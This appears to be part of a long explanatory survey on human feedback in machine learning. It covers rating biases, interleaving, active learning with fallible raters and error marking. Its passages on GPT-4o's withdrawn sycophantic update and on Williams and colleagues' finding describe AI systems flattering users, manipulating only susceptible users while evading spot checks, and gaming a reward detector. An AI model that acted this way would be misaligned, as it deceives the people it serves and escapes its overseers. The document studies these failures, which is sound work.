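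A developer can correct for personal scales by subtracting each rater's average, as long as each person has rated enough items, but this can't undo inflation at the top of the scale. Half of eBay's titles had five stars, and a developer couldn't use those ratings to distinguish perfect titles from merely acceptable ones.

Users also tend to rate towards the prediction a site displays, whether or not it is accurate, as Cosley and colleagues showed in *Is seeing believing?* (2003). This makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose users move 30% of the way from their own opinion to the prediction. If the site predicts four stars for a film that a user would otherwise give three, the user will give it 3.3, and the site will record an error of 0.7 stars instead of 1. Retraining on that rating will also leave part of the error in place.

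The effect should be smaller when people can't see the prediction, and the MovieLens question allows a rough check of this. In a companion experiment with a similar question, members saw only a film's title and poster while they answered. Chen and colleagues found that members' expectations matched the site's prediction, rounded to the nearest half star, 14.9% of the time. When they paired each member's answers at random with the site's predictions for other films, the figure was 13.1%. The two figures are close, so few members can have been copying a number they had seen elsewhere on the site.

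Finally, people don't always give the same item the same rating. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) drew attention to this noise in recommender ratings. On MovieLens, members who rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, gave the same rating 49% of the time. In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), people rated film trailers several times, and only 35% were consistent throughout. About half used two different ratings for the same trailer, and 15% used three or more.

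This inconsistency is the least worrying of these problems because it is mostly random and averages out over many ratings. The two MovieLens ratings correlated at 0.86, so most changes must have been small. A recommender that knew a member's lasting taste perfectly could still make predictions that correlate at about 0.93 (the square root of 0.86) with a single rating. Selection and the influence of displayed predictions are systematic errors that a model learns, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove them.

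### When a direct question works

The MovieLens question produced very useful answers, so the eBay result doesn't mean that companies should stop asking users for their opinions. Chen and colleagues found 551 cases in which a member predicted a rating for an unseen film and rated it at least a day later. The members' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.59 for the best of the recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the member's prediction to all the information the recommenders used reduced the squared error by 26%.

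The members predicted their own ratings better than MovieLens did, even among films that the site ranked highly. For many members, the researchers could compare pairs of films that the member later rated differently. When both films were among the hundred that MovieLens ranked highest for the member, the site's predictions put them in the right order 56% of the time, little better than chance. The members' own predictions did so 70% of the time. This measure is an AUC for each member's own films, and it shows that a system trained on millions of ratings can still be poor at separating items when all of them look good.

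The 551 cases come from more than 26,000 predictions and exclude every film that the member didn't go on to rate. When the researchers gave more weight to cases that resembled the missing ones, the correlation rose slightly, to about 0.75. Members might also have remembered their prediction and repeated it as their rating. To test this, the researchers looked at 238 films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated earlier, typically about four years before. The predictions couldn't have influenced these ratings, which came first, and the correlation was still 0.67. But on these older and more popular films, the recommenders predicted ratings at least as well as the members did.

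Film fans are well placed to predict their own enjoyment because they have information the site lacks, such as whether they like the director or found the trailer dull. An eBay shopper who rates a translation, however, has to understand both languages and compare two titles carefully, and gains nothing from doing so.

### Letting clicks choose between two rankings

Clicks are more plentiful than ratings, since every visitor to a search engine produces some. But the number of clicks is hard to interpret, because people might click more when the results are good or when the first three pages they opened were useless. Comparing this week's clicks with last week's adds noise, because different people searched for different things.

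Interleaving solves much of this by mixing the results of two ranking methods into one list and seeing which method's results people click. One version works like captains picking teams, with a coin toss before each round to decide who picks first. Suppose method A ranks pages in the order P, Q, R, and method B in the order Q, S, P. A wins the first toss and adds P to the list, then B adds Q. B wins the next toss and adds S, then A adds R. The user sees P, Q, S, R without knowing which method added each result. If the user clicks on Q and S, method B wins this search by two clicks to none. After many searches, the method with more wins is probably better.

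Interleaving compares two methods within one search by one person. A user who clicks on everything gives both methods the same credit, so personal habits largely cancel out, unlike in Piki's ratings. Interleaving also avoids the dilution of a set-level score, because each click applies to a particular item.

Researchers tested interleaving on the search engine of arXiv.org, an online archive of scientific papers. They made its results worse on purpose, so they knew which ranking was better and could check whether users' behaviour reflected the difference. They also tried eight measures that describe one ranking at a time, including how often people clicked, rephrased a search or abandoned the results. None of the eight reliably reflected the ranking's quality at the sample sizes available. Two versions of interleaving gave accurate and consistent results.

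A larger search engine might have enough traffic for some of the eight measures to work. Interleaving can also give wrong results if its details are flawed. The paper *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten large experiments in which an older version, balanced interleaving, gave the wrong result three times.

Balanced interleaving can be biased. With a single click, it favours whichever method ranked the clicked result higher. Suppose method A ranks four products P, Q, R, S, and method B ranks them Q, R, S, P. The only difference is that P moves from first to last, but this puts the other three products higher in B's ranking than in A's. If users click at random, B will therefore win 75% of the time.

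Even a fair test based on clicks measures only which results attract clicks, and outrageous fabricated stories can attract many. The arXiv.org experiment worked because its users wanted relevant papers and could judge from a title and a summary whether a paper was worth opening.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

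OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how thumbs ratings entered the training. OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs ratings probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

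An invented example shows how a small change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while users' thumbs score it 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and the thumbs 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall (−0.8 + 0.4). If the weights are 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher (−0.6 + 0.8). Training will then make flattery more common, even though the main signal still has more weight and scores flattery lower.

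OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before its release, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people who have the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI put more trust in the users' positive reactions and released the update.

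The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the training had rewarded. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that flatters more will do better in both training and the test. The expert testers were more useful because their judgments were not part of the reward.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the effect of each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company still considers thumbs ratings useful, particularly a thumbs-down, which usually means that something went wrong. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour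 problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### Users who are easy to mislead

A model that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice, and OpenAI noticed its own within days. A model could also learn to mislead only the people who reward it for doing so. Williams and colleagues (2024) found this happening in language models they trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with the rest.

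If the model had to treat everyone alike, the other 98% would protect the susceptible few by giving manipulation bad ratings. But a chatbot reads what a person has written before it replies. If people's messages reveal that they are susceptible, the model can manipulate them without getting worse ratings from anyone else.

Average ratings and spot checks are poor protection against this behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones. The average rating won't reveal the problem either, because the people it manipulates are satisfied. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so their experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is in products with real users.

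### Learning from what users write next

Most chatbot users never press either thumb, but many react in their next message. They complain that the answer was wrong, repeat an instruction the model ignored, or ask for a clearer explanation. Like eBay's search queries, these messages come from people who want something and have a reason to be specific.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such reactions in two large collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They tested whether a model improves when it learns from what the user said, for example that an answer needed clarifying, as well as from whether the reaction was positive or negative. The model improved on MTBench, a set of short, human-written questions for testing chatbots, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

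The gain on MTBench is better evidence than a rise in user satisfaction would be, because it comes from a separate test rather than the reactions used in training. The WildBench result suggests that the method may fail on harder tasks, possibly because users can easily see when a short answer ignored their instruction but find it much harder to spot the weak point in a long one.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to find out which part of an answer the user objected to. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. The method then shows the complaint to the model and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its original answer if it had known about the complaint in advance. The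 training signal for a word is

ln(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

Suppose the complaint raises the probability of the word "yes" from 80% to 88% and lowers the probability of continuing after it from 60% to 5%. The signal is about +0.1 for "yes" and −2.5 for the continuation, so training keeps the first word and discourages the rest. A thumbs-down would count against the whole answer, including the part that was right.

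The method depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly. That is reasonable when the user repeats a clear instruction, because the user knows what they asked for, but riskier when the user disputes a fact. If a user insists that a correct date is wrong and the model accepts the correction, the correct date will become less likely in the reworked answer and training will discourage it. Training would then make a model that already gives in easily to users more likely to do so.

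Developers therefore have to decide which reactions to learn from. *DRIFT* (2025) bases its training on dissatisfaction, which users express often. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes a selective method that varies with the kind of feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when learning from users during deployment improves a small language model and when it makes the model worse.

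Selecting among users' complaints can remove the mistaken ones but can't reveal errors that nobody complained about. In the experiment with fabricated answers, people liked the subtle falsehoods far more often than they disliked them. A user who believes such an answer will probably say thank you or move on to the next question, and either reaction will look like approval.

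## Active learning and human-in-the-loop training with people who make mistakes

Live feedback covers only what users happen to react to, so a developer may get a thousand ratings of easy answers and none of the hard ones. In active learning, the model chooses what people judge next, which can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for training. But the usual methods assume that people's answers are right, and these methods tend to pick items that are hard for the model, which people may also find hard.

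### One round of the loop

Suppose a news app wants a model that flags fabricated stories. It has 100 stories with labels and 10,000 without. One round of active learning goes like this:

1. Train the model on the labelled stories.
2. Have the model estimate the chance that each unlabelled story is fabricated, and calculate how uncertain each estimate is.
3. Ask a person to label the most uncertain story.
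4. Add the answer to the labelled stories and go back to step 1.

This method is uncertainty sampling, which Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, call the simplest way to choose. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p is the estimated chance that a story is fabricated, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

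| Story | Estimated chance that it is fabricated | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Port strike | 2% | 0.14 |
| Singer's illness | 20% | 0.72 |
| Miracle diet | 55% | 0.99 |
| Alien landing | 97% | 0.19 |

The model selects the miracle diet for labeling. Its predictions about the port strike and the alien landing are already fairly certain, so labels for those would probably improve it little.

Suppose, as an idealised case, that we can line up 1,000 stories from least to most suspicious, and that only the stories beyond some unknown point are fabricated. Active learning can find that point with ten answers by repeatedly asking about the middle story of those that remain, since each answer rules out half of them. Labelling stories at random would take hundreds of answers to find it as precisely.

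### The assumption that answers are right

Researchers call the person in this loop an oracle. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, list four assumptions that traditional methods make about the oracle: it is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available, and charges the same for every question. Herde and colleagues add that real raters get tired and may take longer over a long or complicated item.

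Wrong answers do more damage when each answer determines the next question. If the raters in the idealised case are right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is only 35%. A mistake on the first question sends the search into the wrong half of the line, and no later question corrects it.

Selection can also raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose raters mislabel 5% of clear stories and 30% of borderline ones, and one story in ten is borderline. With random selection, 7.5% of the labels are wrong. If raters label only borderline stories, 30% are wrong. By the rule for random errors in the section on wrong ratings, each of these labels is worth less than a quarter of a randomly chosen one, so the borderline stories have to be more than four times as informative to match random selection.

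Active learning is more likely to select items that people mislabel when people and models find the same items hard. They often do with news. In Allen and colleagues' study, the crowd was much worse at separating true articles from the rest when professional fact-checkers disagreed about them. But a person can easily recognise a half-hidden face that a program fails to recognise, so active learning works as intended there. Selecting uncertain items can also help raters catch fabricated stories. If the model's probabilities are right, about half of the stories it is least sure about are fabricated, and people miss a smaller share of bad items when bad items are common.

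Even with perfect raters, uncertainty sampling also fails to select items the model is confidently wrong about, so a small group of misclassified items far from the model's current boundary between good and bad may never be labeled. Langford's lecture slides, *Active Learning*, give an example in which the error rate settles at 5% however many labels are collected, although 2.5% is achievable. If a model confidently accepts invented references, uncertainty sampling would not send them to raters. Having people also label some randomly chosen items gives them a chance to find such mistakes.

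### Asking again or asking about something new

The most obvious remedy for wrong answers is to ask someone else the same question, but that leaves fewer answers for new items. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, examined this choice using 12 datasets with known true labels. They simulated raters who were right with a fixed probability, and trained decision trees, which classify items through a series of yes-or-no questions.

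Neither asking again about the same examples nor labelling new ones was always better. Asking again worked better on a dataset of mushrooms when raters were right 60% of the time and there were 100 labelled examples. Labelling new examples worked better when raters were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples, because 50 examples limited what the model could learn even from perfect labels. Asking again is more useful when new items are expensive. When an item cost three times as much as a label and raters were right 60% of the time, buying five labels for each item beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

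Sheng and colleagues also tested ways to decide which items deserve more labels. Choosing the items with the most evenly split votes works badly. An item with 600 votes against 400 looks contested, but with raters who are right 60% of the time, that is exactly the split we would expect, and the majority is almost certainly right. Three votes out of three look unanimous but leave a 23% chance of error with the same raters, if both labels were equally likely beforehand. Their better rule combines two scores:

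priority = √(label uncertainty × model uncertainty)

Label uncertainty is the estimated probability, based on the votes alone, that the majority is wrong. It is about 0.06 for a vote of three to none and 0.31 for two to one. Model uncertainty is highest, at 0.5, when the model gives both labels the same probability. At that level, an item's priority is about 0.40 if the vote is two to one and 0.18 if it is three to none. If the vote is two to one but the model is 95% sure of a label, the priority is about 0.13.

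Every item started with three labels, and raters were right 60% of the time. Average accuracy over the course of training was:

| Rule for choosing the next item to relabel | Average accuracy on 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| Take items in turn | 73.7% |
| Label uncertainty | 76.4% |
| Model uncertainty | 78.8% |
| Both | 79.5% |

The combined rule beat taking items in turn on all 12 datasets. Using model uncertainty alone, as ordinary active learning does, was best on three datasets but worse than taking items in turn on two.

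Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, were less favourable to relabelling. They compared it with labelling new items on a fixed budget, for example three labels each for 333 items or one each for 1,000. Extra labels help most when raters are moderately good. Taking the majority of three labels raises accuracy from 75% to 84% if each rater is right 75% of the time, but only from 55% to 57% if each is right 55% of the time. Raters who are right 95% of the time make few errors to correct. With simulated raters who were right 55% of the time, relabelling produced the better model on only five of 12 datasets, all of which had at least 100 features (measurements for each item).

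The number of features matters because a model with many of them can fit almost any pattern, including the mistakes in its labels. A model that can only draw one line, such as "everyone over 65 is a senior citizen", can't fit each wrong label, so it gains more from new examples. This also explains much of the difference from Sheng and colleagues' results, which came from very flexible decision trees. When Lin and colleagues tried flexible models on the same 12 datasets, relabelling tended to work better, although those models were less accurate than the simpler ones.

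Collecting more labels favours labelling new items over relabelling old ones, since a model with enough examples can learn despite scattered errors. In simulations with decision trees, labelling each item once began to work better than labelling items repeatedly at about 60,000 labels when raters were right 75% of the time, and at about 4,000 when they were right 55% of the time.

### Letting the model choose between the two

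Neither study used the model to choose, for each question, between relabelling a story and labelling a new one. The simplest way to do this is to apply uncertainty sampling to labelled and unlabelled items alike, but *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) shows that this can get stuck on the same item. Suppose the most uncertain story already has several matching labels. If another label agrees with them, the majority doesn't change, so retraining produces the same model and the same story is selected again. In the paper's experiments, this often continued indefinitely without improving the model.

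Impact sampling chooses the item whose next label could change the model most. For each candidate, the program retrains the model as if the answer were "good", then as if it were "bad", and counts how many predictions change each time. If an item already has two matching votes, a third can't overturn them, so the program calculates the effect of reversing the majority and divides it by the number of extra votes required. For example, if a reversal would change 6% of predictions but needs three more votes, the item's impact is 2%. An item with many matching votes has almost no impact, so the program moves on to others.

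When simulated raters were wrong 25% of the time, impact sampling produced significantly more accurate models than uncertainty sampling without relabelling. It also did significantly better with real crowd workers' answers on whether sentences stated where someone was born. The difference was not significant with volunteers' labels for galaxy images. Impact sampling is also slow, taking about 26 seconds to choose each sentence, roughly as long as a person would need to label it.

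The results with real workers matter most here, because the simulations made every item equally hard. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that real items differ in difficulty and that real raters' errors are correlated. If most raters misjudge a borderline story, more votes only make the wrong label look more certain.

### Choosing the rater as well as the item

Some raters are better on hard items but charge more. Donmez and Carbonell's proactive learning therefore chooses the rater and the item together, looking for the pair that offers the most value within a budget. The rule for random errors gives a rough idea of how such choices turn out. If a rater is right with probability p, the value of an answer is proportional to (2p − 1)². Suppose an expert charges five times as much as a crowd worker:

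| Story | Rater | Right answers | Value for the price of one crowd answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Crowd worker | 80% | 0.36 |
| Clear | Expert | 95% | 0.16 |
| Borderline | Crowd worker | 55% | 0.01 |
| Borderline | Expert | 90% | 0.13 |

Crowd workers are better value for labelling clear stories, and experts for borderline ones. Because active learning mostly selects borderline stories, it may require experts even when crowd workers could label a random sample well enough.

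A developer rarely knows in advance how accurate each rater is. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2009), in *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling*, estimate each rater's accuracy as the answers come in, with a margin of error, and keep asking the raters whose accuracy could still plausibly be high. A rater with few answers has a wide margin and so still gets questions, while one with a long, poor record does not. On some datasets, this method needed less than half as many questions as asking every rater, and less than a third as many as picking raters at random, to reach the same accuracy.

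The master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) also takes raters' mood and fatigue into account. This reduced labelling errors and, to a smaller extent, improved the trained models. But the raters were simulated, and the simulation assumed that mood and fatigue affect performance, so the result can't show how much the method would help with real people.

### Ignoring unhelpful users

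A company often can't choose its raters, because the people who use the system are the ones who correct it. It can still decide whose corrections to use. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, tested this for a model that sorts documents for a team. Each document goes to a single user, so methods such as Dawid and Skene's, which compare several people's answers to the same item, don't apply. Instead, every user has a trust score:

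trust = times the user's label matched the model's / labels the user gave

One version of the method ignores anyone whose trust is at or below the team's average, and another uses a fixed cut-off. Lockhart and colleagues simulated teams of five and repeated each trial 100 times. Random and systematic errors again had different effects. One user who answered at random did almost no harm, but one who consistently confused certain categories did substantial harm, even though the other four were always right.

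For the confused user, ignoring people with below-average trust helped on both datasets. On news articles, the model became as accurate as it would have been with the reliable users identified from the start. On emails it did not reach that level, and in a few trials it did worse than a model that treated everyone as reliable. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that the model's early mistakes made its predictions disagree with reliable users, so it kept ignoring them.

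This weakness could be much worse with real users. The model didn't influence the simulated users' labels, but real users see its label first and may simply accept it. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time. Four careful users correct every mistake, so each agrees with the model 80% of the time. A fifth approves everything and agrees 100% of the time. The average trust is 84%, so all four careful users fall below it, and the model learns only from the user who never corrects it. Gold items would avoid this, because users' labels would be checked against the right answers instead of the model's.

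### When the savings survive

If raters' errors are independent, active learning is almost as easy as with perfect answers, according to a 2006 proof by Kääriäinen that Lin and colleagues cite. The learner can repeat each question until the errors cancel out. In the idealised search among 1,000 stories, asking five raters each question raises the chance that all ten verdicts are correct from 35% to 92%. This takes 50 answers instead of ten, still far fewer than 1,000.

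The savings shrink as raters approach guesswork, and asking more people doesn't help if they share a mistaken belief about a story.

A developer with both a cheap rater and an expert can train a second model to predict where the two will disagree, as Zhang and Chaudhuri propose in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*. The learner then asks the expert about those items and the cheap rater about the rest. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that this can save expert labels if the cheap rater agrees with the expert on a constant fraction of the items near the boundary between the two classes, not just on easy items far from it.

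### Language models as labellers

Language models are an obvious candidate for the cheap rater. The academic findings that Lambert reports seem to favour replacing people altogether, but Fox and colleagues' model judges were much better at noticing added or altered facts in clinical notes than at noticing omissions, which suggests dividing the work between models and people by type of error.

The judges' scores imply that, if their mistakes were random, training on added or altered facts would take roughly 1.3 to 3 times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge. Training on missing facts would take at least 15 times as many, and no number would be enough with the weakest judge, which did no better than chance. The real numbers are probably higher, since a model that overlooks a missing fact once is likely to overlook it again. Having people judge these notes wouldn't fully solve the problem,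 because clinicians also miss many omissions.

When a language model does the labeling, active learning may also send it the questions it is worst at. If the labeler learned from much the same text as the model in training, both may be unsure about the same items, which are the ones active learning selects. A language model also may not catch people's mistakes, since the AI judges in Wu's experiments accepted swapped preferences much as people did.

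These results favour sharing the labelling between experts and a language model over replacing the experts. A developer could have both label the same small sample, including some items the loop selects, and use Zhang and Chaudhuri's approach to learn where their labels differ. The experts could then spend their time on those items.

### How correcting a system changes the rater

Supplying labels may also change what raters think of the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan tested this with 153 crowd workers in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020). The workers believed they were reviewing a program that draws boxes around faces in photographs, but the researchers had drawn the boxes by hand. Each participant saw three rounds of 30 photographs, and 18 of the 90 had errors.

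One group only marked the program's result for each photograph as right or wrong. The other also corrected the errors by deleting and drawing boxes, and believed that the program would learn from these corrections between rounds. After each round, participants estimated the program's accuracy, which either rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

People who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of the program's accuracy and trusted it less, whichever pattern they saw. The effects were modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation in how far the estimates were from the truth and 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error takes time and makes it more memorable, while people move quickly past photographs that need no correction.

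The two groups also differed in whether they thought the program was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested this belief separately from correcting boxes. The first of its three experiments used the same face task, with accuracy fixed at 80% and 107 participants, some of them from the 2020 data. Believing that the program was learning made no significant difference. Correcting boxes no longer had a significant effect on trust, and its effect on estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. It did make people judge more negatively how the program had changed over time. The support for the abstract's claim that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy comes from the 2020 experiment.

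The other two experiments used a real program that classified passages as coming from history or computer science textbooks and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's classifications and rated the highlighted words, and some also chose better words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on participants' estimates of the program's accuracy or their trust in it, among either 144 crowd workers or 94 computing students.

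Estimated accuracy changed over time in every experiment, even though true accuracy stayed at 80%:

| 2026 experiment | Participants | Estimated accuracy from first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 107 | Fell |
| Textbook passages, fixed order | 144 | Rose |
| Textbook passages, varied order | 94 | Rose |

Honeycutt and colleagues think the tasks differ because a misplaced box is plainly wrong, while which words are most relevant is partly a matter of opinion. People may therefore see the boxes as a list of failures but gradually come to accept the program's choice of words. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in subject, length and whether the program explained its decisions. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity on its own. Believing that the program was learning can't fully explain the rise, because the rise also appeared among people who had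 no reason to believe this.

A developer who retrained a model between rounds and asked users whether it was improving would have been misled in both tasks. The face detector would have seemed to get worse and the text classifier to get better, though neither had changed. Yet nearly all participants could judge single outputs well. In 2020, only four of 157 recruits failed a check that required them to recognise at least 75% of the program's errors and 75% of its correct results. Counting their separate judgements would have measured the program's accuracy much better than asking for their overall impression.

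Active learning could distort impressions further by showing people the cases that are hardest for the model. A model that is right on 95% of items overall may be right on little more than half of those selected for feedback, and someone who sees only those items would reasonably think the model was poor. Honeycutt and colleagues did not test this, since their participants saw the same kinds of items throughout.

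Users' impressions still contain some information about whether a model has improved. In the 2020 experiment, people who saw accuracy rise from 70% to 90% reported much more improvement than those who saw it stay at 80%. But one round of retraining may change accuracy by only a percentage point or two, and the drift in people's impressions could easily hide a change that small. A developer who still wants to use impressions can leave the model unchanged for a randomly chosen group of users while the others get the retrained model. If both groups report the same improvement, the retraining probably didn't cause it.

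## Asking for feedback that locates the error

Participants in Honeycutt and colleagues' study could recognise a single misplaced box but misjudged the program's overall accuracy. Developers can therefore ask users about parts of an output instead of the whole. The answers show the model where a fault lies, and raters often agree more, but answering these smaller questions usually takes longer than rating the whole output.

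### Judging a text clause by clause

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. Raters either gave the whole summary one score or marked whether the source supported each clause, in which case the score was the share of supported clauses. Three people judged each of 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and some of biomedical articles. With clause-by-clause judgments, the typical standard deviation between raters of the same summary fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles, on a 100-point scale. The overall scores for the stories came from an earlier study with different raters, so the articles are the fairer comparison. Some of the improvement also comes from averaging, because mistakes about separate clauses partly cancel out.

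A single error can still have little effect on that average. A summary with one false clause among 20 scores 95%, so a developer who wants the model to learn which clause is false has to train it on the individual clause labels.

Krishna and colleagues also seeded errors, changing names or adding negations in 50 clauses and leaving 50 others alone. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly. Even if all their mistakes were missed errors, they caught 86% of the seeded errors, far more than the third of errors that physicians caught when they edited drafted replies. But the raters had much easier conditions, since half of the clauses contained an error and they had the source in front of them and no other task.

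The median time was 41 seconds per clause, so a summary with 20 clauses takes each rater about 14 minutes. Krishna and colleagues tried two ways to save time. One was to have a program highlight the source passages that seemed relevant. Raters then worked faster on the first few clauses but were no faster or more accurate overall. Most of the raters they questioned said they needed to read the whole source anyway.

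Labelling a random half of the clauses worked better. It ranked summaries much as full labelling did (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), although the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. Krishna and colleagues warn that this may fail when errors are rare. If a summary has one false clause and three raters each see their own random half, there is a 12.5% chance that none of them sees the false clause.

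### Marking errors in translations

A rater can also highlight the faulty words and say how serious the fault is. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators do this for news translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. The translators marked up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence. A perfect segment scored 0. Each major error added 5 points, most minor errors added 1, and a segment too garbled to mark scored 25. A sentence with one major mistranslation and two minor errors, such as clumsy phrases, therefore scored 7.

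With this method, the developer decides how much each error counts. A rater who notices a dangerous mistake can't average it with the text's good points, and the developer can change the weights later without asking anyone to rate the text again.

Freitag and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those from simpler ratings. The translations came from a 2020 competition that had already collected overall scores. Crowd workers had scored the Chinese-to-English translations, and a mix of researchers and translators had scored the English-to-German ones. Freitag and colleagues then had both crowd workers and professional translators rate the same texts on a scale from 0 to 6.

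| Translation | Competition scores | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Translators, 0–6 scale | Translators, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, human paraphrase | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| English to German, best machine system | 3rd | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Chinese to English, second human translation | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Chinese to English, best machine system | 1st | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |

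The competition's crowd workers rated a human translation from Chinese lowest of nine translations, while professional translators rated it above every machine translation. One reason may be that the crowd workers compared each text with another human translation instead of the Chinese original. Freitag and colleagues also think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

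Expertise explains most of the difference in these rankings. Professional translators ranked the systems almost identically whether they marked errors or picked a number from 0 to 6. The form of the question mattered more for single segments, where the two methods agreed only moderately (a Kendall's tau of about 0.5). A model learns from single segments, so this comparison is more relevant to training. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that translators agreed with one another better when marking errors (0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese) than when giving overall scores.

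Error marking still takes a lot of expert time. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking needs about 950 rated segments per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. Taking only three consecutive sentences from each document and covering more documents helps.

### Does the learner need to know where the error is?

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, tested whether marked errors improve a translation model. Ten people, mostly translation students, marked the wrong words in some machine-translated sentences from TED talks and corrected others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long. Training on marks made the unmarked words more likely and the marked ones less likely. Each kind of feedback covered about 1,000 sentences:

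| Feedback used for training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 |
| Corrections | 24.6 |
| Corrections to a fifth of the sentences | 24.1 |
| Marked errors | 24.6 |
| Words marked at random | 24.1 |
| One score per sentence, calculated from the marks | 24.5 |

For the same human effort, marking beat correcting, 24.6 to 24.1. But the last row shows that the location of the errors added almost nothing. The model improved nearly as much when Kreutzer and colleagues reduced the marks to a single score for each sentence, the share of its words that the rater had marked. This suggests that marking may help mainly because it makes raters read closely. A score based on marked words probably reflects closer reading than a quick overall impression does, though the experiment didn't include such impressions for comparison.

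The marks were also less consistent than the corrections. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance as kappa does, was 0.20 between people who marked and 0.54 between people who corrected. But people who corrected left only 0.3% of sentences untouched, compared with 26% for people who marked, and some of their changes were unnecessary. Someone who has to correct a text may treat every sentence as faulty and so have a high false alarm rate.

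Error marks can be useful without training a model. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), a language model could make focused corrections to the marked words when its prompt included the marks and a similar corrected example.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence that locating errors helps. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector to calculate the rewards. One version received a single reward for the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity score. If the score rose from 0.1 to 0.6 after the third sentence, that sentence received −0.5. The average toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with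 one reward and to 0.081 with a reward for each sentence. Both versions used the same detector, so the difference came from the placement of the rewards. However, the detector also supplied the final scores, so the second version may partly have become better at getting low scores from it rather than at avoiding toxic text.

### Separate rewards for separate faults

Wu and colleagues also collected human feedback on answers to questions about short passages. Workers marked phrases that were irrelevant or repetitive, and claims that the passages didn't support. They couldn't mark missing facts in the answer, so they judged whether the whole answer was complete and marked the sentences in the passages that contained the missing information. Workers often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended but agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained one, so Wu and colleagues trained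 the reward model for factual errors on sentence labels.

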